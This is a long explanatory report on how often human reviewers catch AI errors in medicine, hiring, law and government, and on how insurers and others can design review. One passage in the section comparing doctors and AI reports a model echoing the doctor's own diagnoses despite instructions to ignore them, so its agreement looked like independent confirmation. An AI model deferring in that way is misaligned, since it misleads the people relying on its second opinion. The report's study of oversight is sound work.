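Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, measured both kinds of failure in one experiment, using mistakes GPT-4 had made by itself rather than planted errors. Each of 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

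| Form of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Wrong diagnoses followed | Correct diagnoses overridden | Doctors' gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 25–31% | 10–19% | 5.0 points (may be chance) |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 63–80% | 12–25% | 2.5 points (may be chance) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 6–9% | 12.2 points |

The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct, and the figures for the list refer to the first diagnosis on it. A doctor "followed" GPT-4 if their diagnosis matched GPT-4's, so the table includes doctors who would have made the same mistake on their own.

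The list of five options did worst on both kinds of failure. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything else. Step-by-step reasoning gave doctors something to check against their own knowledge. It did better partly because GPT-4 was right more often in that format, but it still outperformed the other two formats after the researchers accounted for this.

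GPT-4 alone still outperformed every group of radiologists, including those it advised.

### Doctors alone, AI alone and both together

This pattern had already surprised researchers two years earlier. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors up to six written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 made no clear difference, but GPT-4 alone did much better than either group. One proposed explanation was that the doctors lacked practice in prompting it.

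In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused the cases and scoring with 70 American doctors and a customised GPT-4. The model analysed each case, compared its conclusions with the doctor's, and criticised both. Some doctors saw its analysis before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards. The 2024 doctors' scores in the table come from *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI from Population Statistics to Individual Care*.

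| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first (averages) | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second (averages) | 75% | 82% | 87% |

In the newer trial, AI clearly helped the doctors, and the remaining gap between them and the AI alone could be due to chance. But using AI sometimes made their answers worse. Among doctors who got the AI's opinion second, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, usually by one point.

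The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it seemed. In a sample of 58 cases that Everett and colleagues checked, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. The doctor's answers sometimes influenced the model even though it had been instructed to disregard them. An adjuster who tells the assistant that she intends to deny a claim could likewise mistake its agreement for independent confirmation.

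People and AI can sometimes do better together than either does alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial, students who used a model made more accurate diagnoses than both the model alone and students without it. Such results seem to be uncommon. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone or the best doctors alone. A meta-analysis across many fields reached a related conclusion.

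That article reports on an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having doctors correct it will probably make the results worse. They acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulations. Some comparisons also put the doctors at a disadvantage. In one, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Two of the four writers have financial interests in medical AI.

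### When a reviewer lowers accuracy

The essay's claim holds for some reviewers and not for others, and simple arithmetic shows where the line falls. Let *b* be the share of AI answers that are wrong, and *f* the reviewer's false positive rate. Let *k* be the share of wrong answers that the reviewer replaces with the right one. This is lower than the detection rate if a doctor sometimes rejects a wrong diagnosis and then chooses another wrong one. Assuming that every rejected correct answer becomes an error, review raises accuracy only if it corrects more errors than it creates:

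*bk* > (1 − *b*)*f*

In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 was wrong in 20% of cases when it gave step-by-step reasoning. The doctors rejected about 70% of its wrong diagnoses, but they also overrode 6% to 9% of its correct ones. Because correct diagnoses were four times as common as wrong ones, the doctors would have had to correct at least 24% to 37% of the errors to match GPT-4's accuracy alone. They must have corrected fewer, since GPT-4 did better alone. So in roughly half or more of the cases where they rejected a wrong diagnosis, they substituted another wrong one.

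A more accurate model is harder to improve on. Suppose a model is wrong in 5 cases out of 100, and a reviewer rejects 6% of its 95 correct answers. The reviewer creates 5.7 new errors, so the results would be worse even if she corrected all five of the model's. Most of the trials described here used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, so reviewers now need to reject a smaller share of correct answers to improve the results.

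The formula counts all errors equally, but some errors often do more harm than others. A doctor may reasonably order several unnecessary tests to avoid missing one blood clot. At the insurer, wrongly overturning a denial costs the company some money, but approving a wrong denial leaves a claimant without money he is owed. If adjusters review only denials, they could make more errors than the assistant and still protect claimants.

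### From written cases to clinics

Written cases differ from clinical work in ways that could make errors either easier or harder to catch. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of one group's cases, and Biro and colleagues planted them in more than a fifth of their drafts, both far higher rates than an organisation would tolerate in practice. Because people tend to overlook rare problems, doctors might catch a smaller share of errors in a clinic.

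A doctor in a clinic, however, can gather new evidence. Everett and colleagues point out that their written cases supplied the patient's history, examination and test results, which doctors normally have to collect themselves. If the AI suggests a stomach bug, a doctor who sees the child can notice fast breathing and test the blood sugar. An adjuster can similarly phone the claimant's doctor to ask whether the January appointment involved any treatment. But both have to suspect a problem first, and they may have other cases waiting.

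Doctors seem to be better at catching some of the errors that models make unprompted. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a 2026 trial of Google's medical model AMIE, general cardiologists reported clinically significant invented content in 6.5% of its responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model identified most of it, and the combination led to fewer errors overall. Many of the inventions were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex. The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out inventions they missed.

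Field data exist mainly for replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI drafts from 2023 to 2025, most of which used simulated messages or old ones with the names removed. In the live pilots, doctors used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those. They seem to have been more careful than the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation, where more than a third sent each flawed draft unchanged. Doctors in a clinic can ignore a poor draft and write their own reply, which may explain part of the difference.

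These pilots commonly measured how much doctors changed a draft or how long the message was. Neither measure shows how often doctors catch errors, since a doctor may soften the tone of a message and overlook a wrong dose. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a much larger study, which analyzed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors and compared AI drafts with real doctors' replies. The study assessed the quality of the drafts, not whether a doctor would have caught the errors in them.

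To measure the detection rate in practice, a hospital would have to keep the original drafts and have other doctors check a random sample against the patients' records. Those doctors could then count how many of the errors remained in the messages patients received.

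## How often reviewers catch AI errors in hiring, law and government

Hiring decisions often have no known right answer, which makes missed errors harder to count than in medical studies, where researchers can count the wrong AI diagnoses that doctors miss. If two applicants are equally good, nobody can call it a mistake to interview one of them, even if the software recommended him because he is white. The error appears only as a pattern over many decisions, so researchers build a bias into the software's advice and measure how closely people's choices follow it.

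### Biased hiring recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people in the United States shortlist male candidates for 16 occupations. In each round, participants read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to pick three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white and two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). Separate raters had judged these four to have about equally strong work histories. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant picked him, so every remaining shortlist had two candidates from one group and one from the other.

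Participants first chose candidates without AI. In three more rounds they saw recommendations that were presented as an AI's but set by the researchers. In one round the recommendations favoured neither group, in another they were moderately biased, and in another they included both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The moderate bias towards white candidates matched the average preference the researchers had measured in three real language models, and the moderate bias against them was the same size. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

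| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

People copied the moderate bias almost exactly. They departed from the severe bias only about one time in ten, even though they could have noticed it within a single round. For low-status jobs, they departed from it slightly more often, about one time in seven.

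Participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were still influenced by them. When the recommendations were severely biased against white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand shifted choices against the usual stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

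The experiment doesn't show that people will hire anyone the software suggests, because the AI never recommended the unqualified candidate. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so participants could follow the AI without picking a weaker candidate, and its recommendation settled an otherwise nearly arbitrary choice. Participants also came from an online research platform, and many had little experience of hiring.

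The experiment shows that a reviewer can pass along a bias without making any single choice that looks wrong. Someone who sees three sets of recommendations has almost no chance of noticing that the software favors white candidates three-quarters of the time.

### How employers review recruitment scores

Participants in the experiment had to look at every candidate's CV, but real recruiters may not. In March 2026 the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* described evidence from more than 30 British employers that had agreed to discuss their recruitment tools. Most thought the software only supported their decisions, because a hiring manager saw the scores and chose who went through. The ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it.

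In one case study, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can also read the candidate's answers. She is trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as automated, even though she clicks the button to reject each one.

The volume of applications explains much of this. In another of the ICO's examples, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Spending five minutes on each would take one person 833 hours, or about six months of work, and employers buy these tools to avoid that work. The ICO found that efficiency and review conflicted most noticeably when employers were rejecting people.

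A manager who reads only the high-scoring applications, marked green, can catch weak candidates among them, but she will catch almost none of the candidates who were wrongly rejected, however carefully she reads. She also won't learn of these mistakes later, because the people she rejects never work for her. The insurer does better in this respect because its adjuster reads the denials, so the errors that go through unreviewed are in the claimant's favour.

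The regulator based these findings on voluntary conversations rather than an audit. It looked at how employers worked but did not measure how many good candidates they lost. Companies that volunteer to talk to a regulator may be more careful than most. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

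### Invented citations in court filings

Legal citations should be much easier to review than job applications, because anyone with access to a legal database can usually find out in a few minutes whether a case exists. Yet lawyers and people representing themselves keep filing documents that cite cases an AI invented.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, tracks the resulting court decisions in a public database. It listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The software vendor Vaquill reported a total of 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month, according to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

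The worldwide figure counts court decisions, not filings. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up, usually a fake citation but sometimes another kind of false argument. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, as Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

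Nobody can calculate a detection rate from this database, because it includes only errors that the filer missed and an opponent or judge later caught. It leaves out errors that everybody missed and those that lawyers removed before filing. The total number of AI-assisted filings is also unknown, so the increase in cases could come from wider use of AI, more suspicious judges or worse checking. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the increase, because better detection should also have added many cases from earlier years.

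Human checks failed in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that in January the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained made-up quotations and legal claims. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day to revising the brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, so the defendants had to write to the court again.

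The lawyer skipped the first check, which should have happened before filing. The second check changed the form of the error but not its substance. This arguably made things worse, because an opponent can detect a false quotation by searching the judgment but has to read the judgment to find that a paraphrase is wrong. Only the other side, who had a strong reason to look for mistakes, caught the error.

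Having a second lawyer sign a brief doesn't necessarily catch AI errors. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had done the research, and the other had signed the brief without reading the cases.

### Why easily checked errors get through

A fake citation looks like a real one, with two plausible parties, a volume and page number, and a court that might well have heard such a dispute. A lawyer who reads the brief for its argument and style will find nothing odd. To catch the fake, she has to look the citation up in a database before she has any reason to suspect it.

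Checking one citation is quick, but a brief may contain dozens. At three minutes each, 40 citations take two hours, which may be most of the time the AI saved. The tempting shortcut of checking only a few doesn't work well. If two of the 40 are fake and the lawyer checks five at random, she will miss both about 76% of the time, and finding five genuine citations will make her more confident in the rest.

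Specialised legal software can still hallucinate, though lawyers may also assume it has solved the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. After confirming that a case exists, someone still has to read it to check that it supports the argument, which takes far longer and requires some legal skill. A person without a lawyer may have neither that skill nor access to a legal database.

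The back-surgery claim involved an error of this second kind, since the doctor's letter was real but didn't support the denial.

### Risk scores and discriminatory advice

Some government software gives officials predictions. American courts, for example, use risk assessments to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again if released before trial. A judge deciding on release can't check the estimate, because the outcome hasn't happened yet.

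In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict the risk posed by real defendants, with or without an algorithm's score. People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm did alone, and they couldn't reliably judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own. Seeing the score also raised their predictions for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants.

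An organisation that audits the algorithm by itself could therefore find it acceptable and miss a disparity that arises only when people decide how much weight to give its advice.

A later experiment by Green and Chen, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), separated people's predictions of risk from their decisions. In it, 2,140 people played officials deciding on pretrial release or government loans. Seeing a risk score made their predictions more accurate, but it also led them to give risk more weight in their decisions, at the expense of considerations such as a defendant's liberty or an applicant's need. This shift counteracted the benefit of the better predictions. It increased the racial disparity in pretrial detention by 1.9% and reduced the aid granted in the loan cases by 8.3%.

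The participants weren't judges, who see defendants in person and have to justify their rulings. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre partly avoided this problem in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) by recruiting 1,400 professionals from banking and human resources in Italy and Germany. They made lending or hiring decisions with advice from either an AI that discriminated or one programmed to be fair.

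The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair AI, although their own prejudices still had some effect. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. As in the American hiring experiment, the quality of the AI's advice affected fairness more than human review did. These participants were professionals, so inexperience can't be the only reason reviewers fail to correct biased recommendations.

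### When correcting the AI takes effort

An insurer can influence how much work it takes an adjuster to disagree with the assistant. If adjusters can approve a denial with one click but must write an explanation to overturn it, they have a reason to approve it.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of requiring reviewers to correct the errors they find. Each of the 2,784 participants saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants had to say whether the figure was correct. Half only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to find and enter the correct one.

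People who had to type the right figure marked fewer figures as wrong, so they accepted more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. They judged 68% of the figures correctly, compared with 66% for the group without the extra step, and the difference disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work acted like a higher flagging threshold on an input screen, reducing both correct and mistaken flags.

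Neither accuracy figure is impressive, because someone who rejected everything would have been right 57% of the time. The researchers scored the last seven tables, and four of them contained a wrong figure. With so many errors to find, missing more of them roughly cancelled out the benefit of making fewer false corrections. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, avoiding false corrections would matter more, and the extra step might raise accuracy. But an insurer that made its adjusters justify every overturned denial could then make more correct decisions overall while wrongly refusing more claimants.

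A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference, and it did not matter whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong. Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better, at least among those who had completed a survey about AI a week earlier. Sceptical participants caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures.

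Requiring people to confirm each step doesn't ensure that they check it. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) gave 63 people, mostly researchers and students, a tool that drafts reviews of scientific literature and stops at three points until the user approves its work. After about 15 minutes of use, 35% of participants reported high trust in its summaries without further human checking. Participants who expected the tool to save them more time also tended to trust it more. The survey measured attitudes, not how many errors these people would have missed.

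### People and AI compared with either alone

The results of a single experiment depend on the task the researchers chose. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how people performed alone, how AI performed alone and how the two performed together, for a total of 370 comparisons.

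Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g* to put different tasks on one scale. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. A positive value means that people with AI did better than whatever they were compared with. Values around 0.2 are conventionally considered small, and values around 0.5 medium.

| People with AI, compared with | Tasks | Hedges' *g* |
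|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | +0.64 |
| The better of people or AI alone | All | −0.23 |
| The better of people or AI alone | Deciding between set options | −0.27 |
| The better of people or AI alone | Creating something | +0.19 (may be chance) |
| The better of people or AI alone | People better than AI | +0.46 |
| The better of people or AI alone | AI better than people | −0.54 |

The first two rows use different comparisons, so they do not contradict each other. If an AI is more accurate than a person, that person can improve by following all its recommendations, as Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. To be more accurate than the AI, the person also has to recognise when it is wrong. A company that compares its staff's accuracy before and after introducing such an AI will see an improvement whether or not they catch its errors,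 and may wrongly credit their review for it.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was equally accurate at both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, while the AI alone scored 73%. They would have scored about the same 69% by following the AI in a random 78% of cases and their own judgement in the rest (55 + 0.78 × 18 ≈ 69). On average, their choice of when to overrule the AI was therefore no better than random.

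People who chose at random between their own answers and the AI's could not have scored above 81% on birds, so the participants must have been choosing well. If their mistakes (19% of cases) and the AI's (27%) were independent, both would be wrong in about 5% of cases. Someone who always knew which to believe would therefore score 95%, and the participants reached 90%. The same calculation gives a maximum of 88% for hotel reviews, so the participants and the AI together knew enough to do much better than 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

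The difference between decision tasks and creative tasks was statistically significant, although the gain for creative tasks alone could be due to chance. In most of the decision tasks, the AI and the person each worked out a complete answer, and the person then chose between them. In creative work they can divide the job, with the person supplying the idea or specialist knowledge and the AI filling in the routine parts. For the insurer, recommending whether to pay a claim is a decision task and drafting the letter is a creative one. Even if the letters are better on average, one can still contain a serious error that the reviewer misses, as the doctors did with two-thirds of the flawed drafts.

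These experiments predate today's more accurate models, which are harder for a reviewer to improve on. But where the law requires a person to decide, a person using AI should be compared with a person working without it, rather than with the AI alone. In that comparison, people using AI did clearly better.

### The effect of feedback

Later work suggests that the average result may be too pessimistic. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that most experiments gave people little chance to learn which cases the AI handled reliably. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants found out the correct answer after each case.

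When people got this feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = +0.12). Without feedback they did slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and feedback can help people learn which explanations to believe.

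None of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so something else about those studies may explain the result. The gain of 0.30 comes from only 24 of the 370 comparisons. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

### Which errors reviewers can catch

The emissions experiment gives the clearest comparison between kinds of error, because the same people reviewed all of them. They caught 82% of errors such as two confused digits, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category in the table, and only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. In one table the AI's figure was correct, but recognising this took knowledge of two ways of measuring emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Lack of knowledge therefore led reviewers both to miss errors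 and to make false corrections.

Beck and colleagues placed each figure directly above its source, so participants could compare them quickly. The invented court cases are just as easy to recognise once a lawyer looks them up, but that means leaving the document to search for each one. Moving the source next to the answer would not have helped participants in the hiring experiments, because they already had every CV in front of them and no single CV could reveal that the software preferred one race.

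The same differences apply to an insurance claim. If the assistant recommends paying €1,200 on a receipt for €2,100, most adjusters will probably notice, provided the receipt is on the screen. If it treats a medical examination as treatment, the adjuster has to know what the exclusion means and read the doctor's letter closely to catch the error. Only a comparison across many claims, such as the paired test, can detect whether the assistant denies slightly more claims from people with Turkish names.

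An adjuster could get better at catching wrongful denials with feedback, but she gets very little. If she wrongly overturns a denial, the insurer loses money and an auditor may ask her about it, but if she wrongly upholds one, she finds out only if the claimant appeals, and few do. She is therefore more likely to learn of her mistakes when she disagrees with the assistant than when she agrees with it.

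## Designing and testing human review

Reviewers miss many AI errors, and how many depends partly on how the organisation sets up the review. An insurer can decide whether its adjuster reads the claim file before or after the assistant's recommendation, how easily she can check each statement, how many denials she handles in a day, and what happens to her when she disagrees. Each of these choices takes time or money, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

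### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

An adjuster who decides before seeing the assistant's answer has something to compare it with. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this order of work on 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing an AI recommendation and could then change their answer, while another saw the recommendation first. Six of the 12 recommendations contained a plausible mistake.

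| | Own judgment first | Recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the wrong advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct when the advice was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Trainees who saw wrong advice first also did worse than a third group that had no AI. Those who judged first did about as well as that group.

The one-point loss under good advice could easily be chance, but the margin of error also allows for a real loss of roughly 12 points. A real loss would matter because good advice is usually much more common than bad. If the true loss were one point, judging first would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong in more than about 6% of cases. At that rate, the gain under bad advice (16.2 × 6%) roughly equals the loss under good advice (1.0 × 94%). An insurer might still prefer judging first for denials, where missed errors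 do the most harm.

Everett and colleagues got a different result with doctors. Overall scores were similar in both orders, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI usually did better than the doctors, so moving towards its answer mostly helped them, whereas half the advice in Yan's experiment was wrong. The best order therefore depends on how often the AI errs and which mistakes do the most harm.

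Judging first also added 92 seconds per case among doctors who followed the instructions, which would come to about 256 hours over 10,000 denials.

Psychologists call this kind of measure cognitive forcing, because it interrupts the habit of accepting an answer. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), it reduces automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But the paper cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of AI advice on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They worked least well for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. An adjuster in a hurry could type "deny" just to reveal the recommendation. Requiring her to name the policy clause and the passage that supports her answer would make this harder.

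The people affected may also benefit when reviewers make an independent assessment before looking at the AI's output. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants' dislike of diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor worked in this order.

### Source evidence beside each claim

People check evidence more often when it is on the same screen as the AI's answer. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Sun and colleagues asked 208 people whether to accept an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims or do more research. Participants could open two evidence documents next to each verdict. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies where AI answers linked to outside sources, 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. Convenience probably explains part of the difference, although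 paid participants with eight claims to check also have more reason to read the evidence than a busy employee does.

Adding a written explanation to the AI's verdict and certainty made people less likely to open all the documents. Between 55% and 57% of those who got an explanation opened them all, compared with 83% of those who didn't. People accepted wrong verdicts about 36% of the time, and the explanations made no clear difference to this rate.

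An explanation can direct people to the evidence. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, had 56 people with clinical training look for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays. Half could open a card that described where to look and what to look for, without giving a diagnosis of its own. When the AI's answer was wrong, this group looked back and forth between it and the X-ray more often, and spent longer on the X-ray. However, the study mainly measured eye movements, and a person can look at the right spot and still misread it.

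At the insurer, the statement "The claimant received treatment in January" should appear beside the sentence in the doctor's letter that supposedly supports it. The adjuster could then see that the letter mentions only an examination. Someone has to build and maintain these links. The assistant may also pick a misleading passage, and it can't link to anything it overlooked, so the screen should show the whole letter and a list of the cover the claimant bought, taken directly from the policy database.

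### When explanations help

*AI Watchdog* describes five studies with a total of 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task unaided. If checking takes as much work as the task, a reviewer gains nothing from the explanation unless she trusts it.

Suppose the assistant recommends a denial "because the doctor prescribed painkillers on 14 January (letter, second paragraph)". The adjuster can check that in seconds. If the assistant instead recommends a denial "because the medical history as a whole indicates a condition that existed before purchase", she has to read the whole history, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save. The second explanation may sound more thorough, but it does little to help her find a mistake.

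Some short statements also take a lot of work to check. To confirm that "no additional cover applies", the adjuster has to search all the cover the claimant bought. An explanation can therefore help the adjuster catch a misread date or clause but do almost nothing to reveal an omission.

A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes explanations that people find plausible from those that are faithful to the model's process. To decide a single claim, the adjuster only needs to know whether the file supports the denial, not whether the explanation is faithful. Faithfulness matters more when the insurer investigates bias, because the assistant could cite the medical exclusion in every denial even if the claimant's name had affected the result.

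### Confidence signals and the 2026 nudge trial

A review screen can also show how likely the AI is to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, tested this on 72 doctors. The same research group ran the earlier Pakistani trial, in which flawed advice lowered the scores of doctors trained to use AI.

The doctors in the new trial had AI training too. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to see the recommendations alone or with a nudge, a prompt that steers people's attention without restricting their choices.

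The nudge had two parts. At the top of the panel, doctors saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. Beside each recommendation, they saw a numerical rating and a coloured light. According to the trial's registration, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

- red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy
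- orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%
- green only at 100%

For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85% and the three ratings were 90%, 80% and 70%, the average would be 80% and the light would be red.

Reviewers scored the answers for diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors who got the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9; *P* = 0.016). If the nudge made a difference only in the three flawed cases, the gain was about 15 points in each.

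That is a useful gain from an easy change, though the size of the gain is uncertain. The trial can't show which part of the nudge worked, because doctors got both parts or neither. The overall score also combines good and bad recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the lights led doctors to reject any good advice.

The lights may work less well on mistakes a model makes by itself. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's advice, so the three rating models had a good chance of recognising it as wrong. If ChatGPT had made the mistake unprompted, GPT-5.1 might have repeated it when rating the advice, and the other two models might have shared it. An insurer should test the lights on real errors from its own files before relying on them.

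A misleading certainty rating can do harm. In the fact-checking experiment, the researchers made the AI equally likely to be right whether its stated certainty was high or low. Participants still accepted 63% of its verdicts when its certainty was high and 47% when it was low. The insurer should therefore check that about 90% of the recommendations rated 90% certain are correct. If they aren't, it would do better to show no rating.

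### Time, training and authority

An adjuster needs enough time to read a letter if she is to find errors in it. In May 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The safeguards it lists include setting a maximum workload per shift and giving reviewers no other duties during review.

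Suppose a careful review takes 12 minutes. An adjuster who reviews for six hours a day can handle 30 denials. If the assistant recommends 10,000 denials a year, or about 45 per working day, the insurer needs two adjusters. With only one, each review would average eight minutes, even if the written procedure required more.

Recorded times can show that a review was too short, but not that a longer one was careful. Nobody can read a four-page medical letter in 40 seconds, but someone who had the file open for 12 minutes may have been on the phone for ten of them. For the same reason, if a timer kept the "approve" button locked, reviewers would mostly learn to wait for it to unlock.

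Training has limits too. The doctors in the earlier Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training and still did worse with flawed advice, and *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes from the mammography experiment that experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it. The EDPS recommends exercises based on known failures. The insurer could base one on the difference between examining and treating a patient. The EDPS also recommends reassessing the review procedure whenever the system changes, because staff may have learned to look for mistakes that the new version no longer makes.

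Adjusters need the freedom to disagree with the system's recommendations, as well as training and enough time. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. The EDPS wants reviewers who suspect a recurring fault to be able to stop the whole system without risking reprisals. At the insurer, an adjuster could then halt all recommendations based on last year's policy wording instead of correcting them one at a time.

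People also report fewer errors when correcting them takes extra work, so the insurer should ask for the same short explanation whether the adjuster upholds or overturns a denial. It should also audit both kinds of decision and set no target for either. These measures will lead adjusters to pay some claims they should have refused.

### A second reader

The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights. How much this helps depends on what happens when the reviewers disagree.

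Suppose 500 of 10,000 recommended denials are wrong. Each adjuster catches 70% of the wrong ones and overturns 6% of the correct ones, and adjusters make their mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | Wrong denials caught, of 500 | Correct denials overturned, of 9,500 | Files read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adjuster | 350 | 570 | 10,000 |
| Two adjusters, either can overturn | 455 | 1,106 | 20,000 |
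| Two adjusters, a third settles disagreements | 392 | 98 | 21,282 |

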